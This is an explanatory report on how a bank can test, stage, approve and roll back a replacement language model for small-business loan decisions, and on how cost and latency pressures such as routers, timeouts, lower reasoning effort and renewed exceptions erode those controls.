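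The figure was even higher for legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, a task close to checking whether a loan file supports a stated reason. Kohli estimated how many independent opinions the nine were worth:

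independent votes = models ÷ (1 + (models − 1) × average error correlation)

At a correlation of 0.391, nine models are equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Two models would be equivalent to about 1.4. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Choosing a challenger from a different provider reduces shared errors only modestly. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between families on a mixture of tests. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Chen also tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on the same 17.

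Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a lower correlation may make little difference. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then:

share both get wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the additional overlap from the models' tendency to err on the same cases. In the loan example, error rates of 15% and 13.5% and a correlation of about 0.61 give a shared error rate of 9.5%, or the 95 applications. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one method. The same drop in the loan example would reduce the shared errors from 95 to about 83. A challenger that was wrong on 80 applications instead of 135 would reduce them to about 71 at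 the original correlation. The bank should therefore give at least as much weight to a challenger's accuracy as to who made it.

That family comparison used open models and read their verdicts from internal activity, which a bank that rents its models can't do. Pairs from different families accepted slightly fewer of the same false claims than pairs from one family under one reading method, and slightly more under the other. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that any judgment that models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement the researcher expects from independent models, and on which models and questions are included. The bank should measure the overlap on its own graded loan files.

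The bank can detect some shared errors without lenders. Gorbett and colleagues give models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. The bank could ask each model, in separate requests, whether an application meets the lending policy and whether the application breaches it. If both models answer yes to both questions, a lender should read the file. The check misses shared errors that both models make consistently, and these may be the majority of shared errors.

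Shared errors matter less if the challenger is only a standby, because the bank would be exchanging one imperfect model for another. They matter more for applicants who apply to several lenders. In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants independently. Some of the 20% were probably poor candidates whom any good method would reject. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports that correlated biases also make this exclusion unequal between groups. If several lenders adopt the same recommended replacement when a popular model is retired, a business wrongly declined by one of them may be declined by the others too.

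### The parallel run

In a parallel run, the bank sends every live application to both models, but only the current model affects the decision. The replacement must process that day's documents as fast as they arrive, on the provider's busy servers.

Parallel runs can reveal faults that earlier tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested software updates for robots and similar systems first in isolation and then in parallel with the version in use. In each round, the parallel run revealed 8 cases of unstable retrying and 17 of drift from policy that the isolated tests had missed. A loan system has no sensors or motors, so these counts don't apply to it, but its timeouts and retries do behave differently under load.

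At 10,000 applications a month, a two-week run covers about 4,700. If the models disagree on 12%, lenders have about 560 files to review. They should begin with those where one model approves and the other declines, then read those where the replacement approves an application the old model referred. As in the earlier test, they shouldn't know which model made which recommendation. They should also read a random sample of perhaps 200 files where the models agree, to estimate how many errors the models share.

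For each disagreement, the lenders record which recommendation was right and what caused the difference. The replacement may have misread a lease, or the prompt may have been vague about what counts as recent trading. Some differences will be due to chance, because running the same model twice would produce different recommendations on about 40 of the 4,700 applications.

The review will also reveal mistakes by the old model, which is still making real decisions. If lenders find that it wrongly declined a business, the bank should reopen the application as well as recording the error as evidence for the replacement.

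During a parallel run, the credit team doesn't handle the replacement model's referrals or work from its summaries, so the bank can't yet tell whether staff will catch the model's errors.

### A small share of live applications

In the next stage, called a canary release, the replacement decides a small share of applications. In ordinary software, this can be quick. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends sending 5–10% of traffic to a changed prompt and monitoring response times, errors and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours.

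For the invented bank, 5% of two days' applications is about 33. If the replacement made a serious mistake on one application in 100, there would be a 72% chance of seeing none. A trial that short would reveal crashes and unreadable answers but provide little evidence about the quality of lending decisions. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that research on staged releases mostly concerns software judged by user engagement or system performance. Few researchers have formally studied how well staged releases work for models when the incoming cases are changing.

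The bank can account for changes in who applies by choosing the replacement's live share at random and comparing the two models over the same days. But in a week when the replacement decides 25% of applications, the two groups' approval rates could differ by 4 or 5 percentage points by chance alone. It is better to keep running the old model on the replacement's share without using its decisions, so that the bank can see exactly which applications the old model would have decided differently.

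During the 5% stage, staff should check each of the replacement's recommendations before it takes effect. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests that a system able to change records or start outside processes may need silent running or human approval instead of a live trial. The same caution applies to loan approvals because they are hard to reverse. Checking 17 files a day would take about three hours. The bank can then raise the replacement's share to 25% and then 50%, with a week at each step, and have staff check a sample.

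Restricting the trial to small loans would limit the losses from bad approvals, but the bank would learn nothing about how the replacement model handles large loans. If the bank starts with small loans, it should add larger ones before it increases the share of applications the replacement handles.

### Stopping and going back

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends setting the criteria for stopping before a limited release begins. The invented bank might stop the trial if any of these happens:

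- staff find that the replacement approved an insolvent business
- the software can't read two or more answers in one day
- referrals exceed what the credit team can review for two days in a row
- in any week, the replacement declines at least five more farms than the old model would have

Someone must also have the authority to stop the replacement. Automated trading desks have long had "kill switches", and Shen (2025), in *GenAI on Wall Street*, writes that their procedures need to settle who can halt trading, who investigates, and who confirms that the fix works and closes the incident. Shen adds that individual desks may first write these procedures without any independent check, which can leave a firm with several dozen different versions. For the loan system, the engineer on duty should be able to stop the replacement without asking anyone, but only the validators should be able to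 restart it. Applicants can lose loans if the engineer stops it too late, whereas a false alarm delays the bank by a few days.

Rolling back to the old model means restoring the whole configuration, as *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) argues. If engineers restored the old model but left the new prompt in place, the bank would be running a combination that nobody had approved. The bank should practise the rollback before the live trial and time it.

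Rollback doesn't reverse the decisions already made. If a fault affected 25% of applications for three days, about 250 businesses received a recommendation from the faulty system. The bank should rerun those applications through the old model, have lenders review the ones where the recommendations differ, and contact any business it wrongly declined. It will probably have to keep the loans it has already paid out.

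Once the provider retires the old model, the bank can no longer roll back to it or use a scheme like Sheng and Lu's that sends risky cases back to it. The bank can then go back only to its challenger or to manual decisions. Some deployers lose the rollback option earlier. Nagvekar warns that two successive versions of a model may not be available in the same Microsoft region, which would rule out both a parallel run and a rollback there.

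### Missing repayment records

None of these stages lasts long enough to show which loans businesses will repay. Even a year later, the bank will have repayment records only for the businesses it lent to. Leaving referrals aside, the evidence it eventually gets depends on which model was making the decisions:

| Old model | Replacement | Parallel run, old model decides | Live share, replacement decides |
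|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approves | Repayment known | Repayment known |
| Approves | Declines | Repayment known | Unknown |
| Declines | Approves | Unknown | Repayment known |
| Declines | Declines | Unknown | Unknown |

A parallel run can therefore show whether the replacement was right to decline businesses that the old model approved. It can't test the replacement's approvals of businesses that the old model declined, so the bank needs the live share for those, with the old model's silent recommendations stored alongside.

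Suppose the old model approved 200 businesses during the parallel run that the replacement would have declined. A year later, 5% of all approved businesses have failed to repay, compared with 30 of these 200, or 15%. The replacement detected greater risk, but it would also have turned away 170 businesses that repaid. At the earlier costs of €20,000 for a bad approval and €2,000 for a bad decline, the bank would have saved €600,000 and lost €340,000, while the 170 businesses would have gone without a loan.

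No stage provides repayment records for businesses that both models decline. A bank could lend small amounts to a few of them, chosen at random, and accept the losses as the cost of learning whether they repay. If it lent €5,000 to each of 50 businesses and 15 repaid nothing, the experiment would cost €75,000. Without such an experiment, the bank has to rely on lenders' opinions of these files.

### Who approves the switch

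The invented bank should divide the approval among three people or teams. The head of lending, who is accountable for the loan system, proposes the switch. The validators, who don't report to the head of lending, set the pass marks and run the final test. The chief risk officer makes the decision.

The validators need the power to refuse the switch. In its letter introducing SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve said that effective challenge depends partly on incentives, so the bank shouldn't pay validators a bonus for completing the switch. If the validators refuse, the head of lending should be able to appeal to the chief risk officer. The chief risk officer should be able to overrule them only in writing, and the written approval should limit the model's use and set an expiry date.

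American guidance leaves banks to work out such details. According to Orrick, SR 26-2 replaced specific duties for boards and senior managers with general principles such as clear roles and accountability. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies mention conflicts of interest between the people who develop models and those who validate them. They expect internal audit to check whether the process is rigorous, not to repeat the validation. In its framework for examiners, the OCC (2026) suggests that uses with more serious consequences may warrant more independent validation. Morrison Foerster notes that the framework also refers to approval authority at meaningful points in a system's life. For the loan system, sensible points would be before the live trial and before the replacement takes over all applications.

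A small lender without a separate validation team could hire an outside reviewer, or ask someone from another department who understands lending, as long as that person can stop the switch.

*Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026) draws on experience of validating language model systems at financial institutions. It treats a move to a new foundation model as a controlled change, which should prompt new tests on cases the old system handled acceptably, on known failures and on high-risk situations. The evidence then supports approval, conditional approval or rejection. Conditional approval is useful when a fault affects only part of the work. If the replacement misreads farm accounts, for example, a bank can approve it for all other customers and have staff handle the farms.

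The approval record should be complete enough for someone who wasn't involved to understand the decision two years later. Combining the contents that Payzun and colleagues recommend with the trial log in *Evidence-Governed Adoption*, the invented bank's record would include:

- the exact configuration approved, and the one it replaces
- what the system may decide, and any limits on it
- the pass marks, the results for each type of case and the known weaknesses
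- who will fix each weakness, and by when
- the stop rules, who can apply them and the last date on which rollback is possible
- the start and end of the live trial, the number of applications, any alerts or rollbacks, and what the bank did for the applicants affected
- objections to the switch and the replies to them
- who approved it and when the approval expires

The approval should expire after a year or on the provider's earliest possible retirement date, whichever comes first. It should lapse sooner, even during the trial, if the bank changes the configuration or starts using the system for something new, such as larger loans. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* treats any version altered during a live trial as a new candidate, unless a separately justified procedure covers such changes. If engineers correct the prompt when the replacement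 is handling 25% of applications, the validators should grade that correction and decide which tests to repeat before the bank moves to 50%.

### Use before validation

Sometimes the old model will become unavailable before the validators finish assessing its replacement. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies say that validation generally comes before a model's first use, but accept that circumstances such as "an urgent business need" may require a bank to use the model sooner. They then expect the bank to pay closer attention to the model's limitations, tell the relevant people about them, and decide on suitable controls, such as limiting the model's use and monitoring its performance more closely.

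SR 26-2 doesn't cover generative AI, so the invented bank can't rely on this passage as permission, but the pattern is still reasonable to copy. For the loan system, besides capping loan size as suggested earlier, the bank could tell the credit team which types of file the validators haven't tested and have staff check every decline before it takes effect.

These controls are expensive. Suppose the model declines 3,000 applications a month and approves 1,500 above the cap. Checking these 4,500 decisions at ten minutes each would take 750 hours a month, the work of about five full-time staff. But the expense usefully gives the head of lending a reason to want the validation finished.

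Whether a model's retirement counts as an urgent need is debatable. The bank has little choice if the provider suddenly withdraws a model for safety reasons, but if the bank had six months' notice and started late, it created the need itself, even though the need is just as real on the last day. The bank also has to compare using an unvalidated model with the alternatives, including a validated challenger or a slower service run by staff. Permission to use the unvalidated model should state who granted it and when it ends, since an exception with no end date can become routine. Morrison Foerster lists control exceptions among the matters a bank may include in its internal reports under the OCC's framework, and late starts belong in those reports too.

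### A retirement 60 days away

Suppose the bank's model provider gives 60 days' notice, the minimum that Anthropic promises. The bank has no challenger. It chooses a new-generation model from the same provider, so it already has a contract, and the swap is grade 4. Four lenders can each spend three hours per working day reading files.

| Step | Days the bank would like | 60-day plan |
|---|---|---|
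| Choose the model; set pass marks and stop rules | 5 | Days 1–4 |
| Adapt the prompt | 14 | Days 5–18 |
| Test and parallel run, at the same time | 41 | Days 19–36 |
| Decide whether to approve | 4 | Days 37–39 |
| Live trial in steps | 21 | Days 40–52 |
| Full use, with the old model still available | 14 | Days 53–60 |
| Total | 99 | 60 |

The test takes the most time. As calculated earlier, a one-point margin requires about 7,400 cases. If the models disagree on 12% of them, two lenders must each read those 888 files, which takes 296 hours in total. Reading another 300 files to look for severe errors takes 50 hours. Working a combined 12 hours a day, the four lenders need 29 working days, or about 41 days including weekends.

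The 60-day plan gives the lenders about 13 working days, enough to grade roughly 2,600 cases. An equally accurate replacement would have a 38% chance of passing, instead of 80%. The bank could choose a two-point margin on day 4, which would raise the chance to about 91%, but it would be accepting up to 200 additional wrong recommendations a month. Borrowing four more lenders for those weeks would probably be better. The bank could also keep the one-point margin, use the replacement under the limits above if the result is inconclusive, and continue grading after the switch.

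The live trial falls from three weeks to 13 days, with a week at 5% of applications and six days at 25%. The replacement would decide about 620 applications instead of about 1,870. If it made a severe error on one application in 1,000, the chance of at least one such error during the trial would fall from 85% to 46%.

The trial is also the step most likely to shrink further, because it comes after everything else and the shutdown date is fixed. If adapting the prompt takes ten days longer than planned, the bank will have only three days of live trial, unless it gives up the final week in which it can still return to the old model.

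With a validated challenger, the bank could spend three days confirming that the model still passes on fresh cases, two weeks on a parallel run and three days on the decision. A full three-week trial would then end on day 41, leaving 19 days in which the bank could still return to the old model.

Without a challenger, the bank should treat day 39 as the deadline for deciding what will handle applications after day 60. If the replacement has failed by then, the credit team has three weeks to prepare for manual decisions. The team normally reviews about 1,000 referred applications a month and would have to review all 10,000, so the bank would need to bring in more staff or warn applicants of a long wait.

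## How cost and latency pressure weakens the controls

In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase replaced the value-at-risk model in its Chief Investment Office, the unit that invested the bank's surplus deposits. Value-at-risk is an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a few days in a hundred. The office's large positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts, had pushed the whole bank over its value-at-risk limit. The bank temporarily raised the limit while its reviewers worked on the new model. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, states that the new model cut the office's reported risk from $132 million to $66 million.

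The bank's own task force later found some evidence that this pressure had made the reviewers hurry and overlook faults. *The Importance of Excel*, a 2013 blog post that quotes parts of the task force's report, shows that the model ran in a series of spreadsheets and that staff had to copy and paste data from one to the next. The reviewers noticed this but approved the model anyway, saying that the office should automate it and correct another significant flaw. After the losses, they discovered that the office had never automated it.

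They also found that the spreadsheet measured changes in rates incorrectly, dividing each change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 100 to 104, the spreadsheet should have calculated 4 ÷ 102, or 3.9%, but it calculated 4 ÷ 204, or 2.0%. Because the sum is twice the average, the error halved every measured change and made the portfolio look less volatile than it was. The office lost about $6 billion, according to Treasury & Risk (2013), and the bank went back to the old model in May 2012.

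The case shows that a replacement can get through review because people want its results, and that a conditional approval does little if nobody checks the conditions. But the pressure came from a risk limit, not from cost or response time, and the model measured risk while traders made the decisions. A correct figure might not have stopped them, since the Senate subcommittee found that the office exceeded several other risk limits in the same months. In its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), JPMorgan Chase blamed poor judgement and escalation, and scrutiny that had not kept pace. This is also a single case, famous because it went badly, and nobody has counted the hurried reviews that did no harm.

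Pressure to save money or time usually affects a language model system less visibly. Engineers change a threshold or a time limit, and often nobody thinks of this as replacing the model.

### Routers and cascades

A router picks a model before any model has answered. A cascade starts with a cheap model and passes the case to a stronger one if the first answer looks doubtful. Both save money by keeping "easy" cases away from the expensive model.

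*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) describes a common design in which a router estimates the probability that the strong model would give the better answer, and uses that model only if the estimate is above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the bill. Suppose an engineer at the invented bank raised its router's threshold from 0.3 to 0.4, cutting the strong model's share of applications from 60% to 45%. The cheap model would then handle another 1,500 applications a month. If the strong model were right on 84% of those and the cheap one on 78%, the bank would make 90 more wrong recommendations a month.

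The engineer edited one number, and the validators had already approved both models, so they might never see the change. If the two models disagree on 12% of the 1,500 applications, the edit changes 180 recommendations, or 1.8% of the total. Under the grading table, a change of that size would be at least grade 3 and require an independent test of accuracy.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used an automatic switcher to choose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, both under the same product name. The switcher broke for part of a day, and chief executive Sam Altman said GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). Altman also said that OpenAI was adjusting the decision boundary, the rule for which model gets which request.

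A bank could test routers before using one, but the usual way of choosing, which is to pick the cheapest one that passes, is unreliable. In *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) built a range of routers and audited them on fresh data against a maximum error rate and a minimum share of requests answered. At least one router met both limits in 92% of trials. In 32% of those trials, the cheapest router that had passed then broke a limit on new requests, by an average of about 3 percentage points.

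This happens partly because a cheap router tends to sit close to the limits, so it can pass an audit by chance, and choosing the cheapest of many routers favours those that passed this way. Choosing the router on one set of data and auditing it on another reduced the failures only to 21%. Most of the broken limits concerned the share of requests answered. In the loan system, this would probably mean more referrals to staff, so a router that reduces model costs could increase staff costs.

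The savings are also uncertain. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared routing methods on the same models and questions. Several recent ones, including the commercial router OpenRouter, neither beat the best single model nor reliably cut costs without losing accuracy. The comparison is slightly unfair to the routers, because Li and colleagues identified the best single model after seeing all the results, which a deployer can't do. In the tests of small models, routers struggled on questions that no more than three of the 20 models could answer, and two of the better routers got only 23% to 25% of these right.

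Routers are particularly weak on unfamiliar cases. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026), no router beat the best single model on kinds of question it had not seen before, even when cost was ignored. A recession would produce such cases for a lender. *Smart Model Routing* reports that a router trained on one pair of models can work with another pair, but less well when the new models' performance differs on different questions than the original models' did. A bank that replaces either model therefore has to retest the router as well.

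Routing can also treat groups of applicants unequally. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) warns that a router may send some users or topics to less reliable models while the average looks fine. If the bank's router treated short files as easy, and sole traders sent shorter files than companies, sole traders would mostly get the cheaper model. The bank would need to compare both approval rates and how often each group reaches the strong model.

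A cascade has a different weakness, because it sends only doubtful-looking answers to the more expensive model. A confident mistake by the cheap model therefore becomes the decision. In Sheng and Lu's tests, a model's confidence only weakly predicted which new cases an update had made worse, which suggests that such mistakes could be common.

These results all come from public test questions. No lender seems to have published how often it changes its routing thresholds, or whether it tells its validators when it does.

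### Time limits and fallback models

Software that calls a rented model usually stops waiting after a set time. The pass mark suggested earlier allowed 5% of answers to take longer than 20 seconds. Suppose the loan system stops waiting at 25 seconds, 3% of calls reach that limit, and the software then sends the request to a smaller, faster model. That model decides 300 applications a month, and the software logs them as successful requests. If the team added the smaller model only to prevent error messages, they may never have validated it.

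The 300 are unlikely to be typical. A model tends to take longest on long or complicated files, which may be the ones where the main model's extra ability matters most. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, measured this effect in a simulated laboratory. A model had to accept or reject a sample, and if its answer came late, the system rejected the sample automatically. They scored each answer by how much better it was than rejecting the sample. When Claude Haiku 5.5 reasoned before answering under a 2.1-second limit, its late answers were worth about five times as much as its on-time ones.

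It is therefore a mistake to measure accuracy and punctuality separately and multiply them. If every answer is usable, the mistake has a simple size:

overestimate = share on time × share late × (average value of late answers − average value of punctual answers)

In the loan system, suppose the main model is 5 percentage points more accurate than the fallback on the 97% of applications it finishes in time, and 20 points more accurate on the other 3%. If the bank assumes the slow applications are typical, it overestimates the system's accuracy by 0.97 × 0.03 × 15, or about 0.44 points, which is 44 applications a month. It would expect the fallback to cause 16 additional mistakes a month, when the actual number would be 60.

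A busy server makes this worse. Barazandeh and colleagues ran a small open model on a single chip and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. The share of reasoned answers that met a 45-second limit fell from 79.2% to 1.4%, while the server's total output tripled. An engineer watching only total output would have thought the system was doing well. A bank using a large provider is unlikely to see so large a drop, because the provider can spread its load over many chips, but the bank's fallback rate could still jump on the busiest day of the month.

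The laboratory tasks were artificial, and the time limits in the main tests were much shorter than a lender would need. The effect also depends on the model. Barazandeh and colleagues detected no benefit from reasoning and no effect of the deadline with Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose quick answers were already good. A bank can easily measure the effect in its own system by letting late requests finish in the background and comparing their answers with the fallback's.

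Response time can also rule out a better model before deployment. Verint dropped one of its most accurate candidates because it was too slow, but it made that decision openly and based it on test results. A time-out in a live system also sacrifices accuracy for speed, one applicant at a time, without anyone approving the decision.

### Reasoning effort and context

Many models now have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much reasoning text the model generates before it answers. Providers charge for that text and users wait for it, so lowering the setting is one of the easiest ways to save money and time, and it doesn't change the model's name or version.

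Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the best-documented case, in which the company made three changes to its own programming tool, Claude Code, in March and April 2026.

- On 4 March, it lowered the default effort from high to medium, because the tool sometimes thought for so long that it appeared to have frozen. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users complained, and it reversed the change on 7 April.
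- On 26 March, it began clearing the model's older reasoning from conversations that had been idle for an hour, to make them cheaper to resume. A bug made this happen on every later turn, so the model forgot why it had done things. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction limiting the length of answers. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

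None of the three changes altered the model's weights or the service that Anthropic sells to developers, so a bank renting the model directly would have been unaffected. But a bank could easily make the same changes to its own system. Anthropic had trouble finding the cause of users' complaints because the changes affected different users at different times and the complaints at first looked like ordinary variation. Most users kept the medium setting even after the company made the choice more visible, and Fortune (2026) reported that some paying users of its other products could not change the default at all.

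Experimental results differ on how much reasoning effort helps. When Barazandeh and colleagues ignored time limits, a little reasoning cut Haiku 5.5's average loss from poor decisions by 79%, but medium and high effort brought no further detectable gain. In *DecisionPivot* (2026), a test of models' decisions on contrasting cases, GLM-5.3 scored 81.5% at its lowest effort setting and 93.5% at a higher one, though the two runs also differed in randomness and maximum answer length. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) compared models' marks with people's. More effort generally helped, but the two smallest GPT-5.4 models did better with no reasoning than with a little.

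*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a series of forced choices at five effort levels, and the split between the options stayed within about three percentage points. However, the model hardly used the extra effort, showing reasoning in 3% of answers at the high setting and in none at medium.

More effort doesn't always mean better answers either. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran eight models at every effort setting each model offered. On a test of 89 computing tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five tasks at the setting above high that it had failed at high, but failed eight that it had solved. They ran each task only once per setting, and their repeated runs on another test suggest that many such reversals are due to chance. Still, the bank should expect a change of effort to produce both gains and losses, as a change of model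 does.

Turning off a model's reasoning may not save money. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna could solve at every reasoning setting, turning reasoning off cost 4.6 times as much as low effort, because the model took about 21 steps instead of five. This applies to systems that let a model take many steps. A loan system that makes a single call per application would probably cost less to run with reasoning off.

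Another common saving is to shorten the context, the text that the model receives with each request. Suppose the bank validated the model with retrieval software that supplied twelve passages from each applicant's accounts, and an engineer later cuts this to eight. Most recommendations will stay the same. But if a note about an expensive lease usually ranks ninth, the model will no longer receive it, and will recommend approving some businesses that can't afford their rent.

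### Second checks and human review

Checks on the model's output are an obvious target for savings because they add cost and delay to every case and usually find nothing.

Suppose the invented bank pays for a second model to check whether the file supports the reasons given for each decline. Of 3,000 declines a month, 60 have a false reason, and the check catches 42 of them. To save money, the bank starts checking a random tenth of the declines. The check now catches about four. The monthly report shows that the number of false reasons found has fallen by 90%, which a manager could mistake for an improvement. The report should give the number of declines checked and the share of them found to have a false reason, which has stayed at 1.4%.

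Human review can shrink without anyone deciding to cut it. In the earlier example of 400 extra referrals a month, a credit team of the same size would have about seven minutes for each file instead of ten, though the process chart would still show a person reviewing every referral. A manager might also rewrite the prompt so that the model refers fewer cases, which would remove human review from the cases no longer referred and change the validated system.

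A safety check can disappear when a provider removes a feature for other reasons. The Decoder reports that OpenAI withdrew its automatic router from free ChatGPT users, who now have to select a reasoning model themselves. These users also lost a protection, because the router had been sending messages that showed signs of psychological distress to models designed to handle them. OpenAI said that free users preferred the standard chat. The Decoder notes that routing was also expensive, since it had raised the share of free users reaching reasoning models from under 1% to 7%.

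Evidence from lenders is scarcest on this point. Banks know how long their staff spend on each file and how often they overrule the model, but none seems to have published how those figures change after a bank replaces the model or cuts its budget. Any estimate of how many more errors loan reviewers miss when hurried is therefore a guess.

### Shrinking tests and renewed exceptions

Prices are falling so fast that a deployer always has a cheaper model to consider. An earlier analysis by the research group Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given level of performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. The group's September 2026 paper, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated the usual factor at about 13 a year. If the bank pays €0.30 per application, its model costs €3,000 a month. After a year at that rate,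 the same quality might cost about €230 a month.

For the loan system, this saving is small compared with the possible losses, though for many systems it is an easy one. A bad approval costs €20,000, so one more every seven months, or about one in 72,000 applications, would cancel the saving. Even the 7,400-case test described earlier couldn't detect a change that small. The head of lending should therefore have little reason to accept a less thorough test to reduce the bill. The pressure is more likely to come from a company-wide target for AI spending, or to arise in systems such as card fraud detection, where the volume is far higher and a customer is waiting at the till.

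Testing is easy to cut because its cost is immediate and its benefit may never be visible. In the 60-day plan described earlier, a fixed shutdown date shortens the test and then the live trial. When a swap is voluntary, the bank often sets its own deadline, such as the end of a quarter or the start of a cheaper contract, and can move it. Few of the code changes in Kim's study of retirements mentioned tests, though many of those projects were hobbies.

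If the tests aren't finished by the deadline, the bank may allow the new model to run under an exception. Suppose the chief risk officer permits this for 30 days. A month later, the validators need more time, and the head of lending asks for a renewal. Nothing seems to have gone wrong, because a business that borrowed last month hasn't had time to miss many payments. The chief risk officer agrees, and agrees again the next month for the same reason. After five renewals, a model that nobody has validated has processed 60,000 applications.

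Each renewal is also harder to refuse than the one before, because the provider has shut down the old model, the extra reviewers have returned to their usual jobs, and the validators have started on other work. The lack of complaints becomes the evidence for continuing, although businesses that the model wrongly declined may not know they have grounds to complain.

JPMorgan's spreadsheets are the closest well-documented parallel, because the bank kept using a model approved on the assumption of repairs that were never made. How often this happens with language models is unknown. Banks report exceptions internally, and supervisors may see them in examinations, but neither seems to publish how many there are or how long they last.

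### The case for moving quickly

Slow approval does harm too. In the earlier test, the replacement was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than the model in use. If that estimate is right, every month of delay means about 150 more wrong recommendations, and a three-month queue for validation means 450. The European Banking Authority eased its approval rules for capital models partly because banks were waiting to correct known weaknesses. Waiting a week for a lender's answer also harms businesses, and some will borrow elsewhere on worse terms.

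Cheaper reasoning settings are sometimes the right ones. Barazandeh and colleagues found no detectable benefit from more than a little reasoning. Sun and colleagues started each task at the lowest effort and raised it only when a correctness check failed, which matched or beat the highest effort on every test and cost less for most of the commercial models. The method needs a reliable way to tell that an answer is wrong. Programmers can run tests, but a lender doesn't know for a year or more whether a decision was wrong. The bank could still use the method for parts of the work, such as extracting figures that must add up to the total in the accounts.

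More review isn't always effective. Anthropic's caching bug got past several human and automated code reviews, the company's tests, and the staff who used the product. A bank that adds an approval step after every failure may slow itself down and catch few additional errors.

Cheaper models also make testing cheaper. Running 7,400 applications five times through each of two models takes 74,000 requests, which cost €22,200 at €0.30 each. If the price fell 13-fold, they would cost about €1,700. But lenders would still need 296 hours to read the files on which the models disagree, which would cost €17,760 at €60 an hour. The total cost of the test would fall from about €40,000 to €19,500, nearly all of it for the time spent reading files.

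The price per request can also mislead. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of how the price of a given level of performance has changed, found that the cost of running standard tests had stayed flat or risen. Newer models are often larger and produce more text. The study suggests that even when the price of a given level of performance falls, someone who always tests the latest model may not pay less.

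These are good reasons to validate faster and to question expensive settings. They justify lowering the effort setting only if the bank has tested the lower setting, found it good enough and approved it. Without that test, the bank can't know whether it has the better model that the argument assumes.

### Countermeasures

The bank should approve the speed and cost settings together with the model. For the loan system, these would include the reasoning effort, the maximum answer length, the number of passages, any routing threshold, the time limit and what happens when it expires. Changing any of them would then require a screening run, as a new model version does, but most changes will be small and need only a light check. Engineers can still adjust settings within a tested range. If the validators have tested time limits of 20, 30 and 60 seconds, for example, an engineer could switch between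 those without asking.

Anthropic adopted similar controls after its three mistakes. It now runs a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes the tool's system prompt, and removes lines one at a time to measure their effect. It also promised a waiting period, more tests and a gradual release for any change that might trade intelligence for something else.

A bank that uses a router should require it to beat the limits by a margin. When Hu and colleagues considered only routers that passed both limits by 10 percentage points, the share that later failed fell from 32% to 1.8%. A method that combined a 5-point margin with an allowance for sampling error reduced it to 0.7%. Both methods still found an acceptable router in about 86% of trials, though the second method's choices cost more to run than the cheapest routers. A 10-point margin is large for lending, where good models may differ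 by only one or two points, so the bank would do better to audit on more cases and use a smaller margin.

Waiting may be the best remedy for time-outs. A business asking for a loan doesn't need an answer within seconds, as a customer at a till does, and the 25-second limit probably exists because a web page has to show something. The bank could use that page to promise a reply by the next morning and queue the application for the approved model. If the queue is still stuck a day later, a validated fallback can take over. The fallback needs testing on slow files in particular, since those are the ones it will get. Staff could also decide the 300 slow files themselves, which would take 50 hours a month at ten minutes each.

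Exceptions should expire automatically. The bank can store the expiry date with the configuration, and from that day the software sends every application to staff or to a validated model. Anyone who wants to extend the exception then has to ask and explain what the validators have finished since the last request. Someone more senior than the person who granted the first renewal should decide on the second. The same mechanism can enforce the conditions of an approval. If JPMorgan's approval had lapsed when the office failed to automate its spreadsheets, someone would have had to look at them again.

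None of this works unless the bank knows what is happening, so it needs to track a few counts regularly. The validators should collect them, because the lending team has a stake in the results. The warning levels below are invented.

| Indicator | Possible warning level |
|---|---|
| Decisions made by a configuration nobody has validated | Any |
| Decisions made by the fallback model | More than 1% in a week |
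| Share of applications that a router sends to the cheaper model | A move of 2 percentage points without an approved change |
| Staff time per referred file | A fall of a fifth since the last approval |
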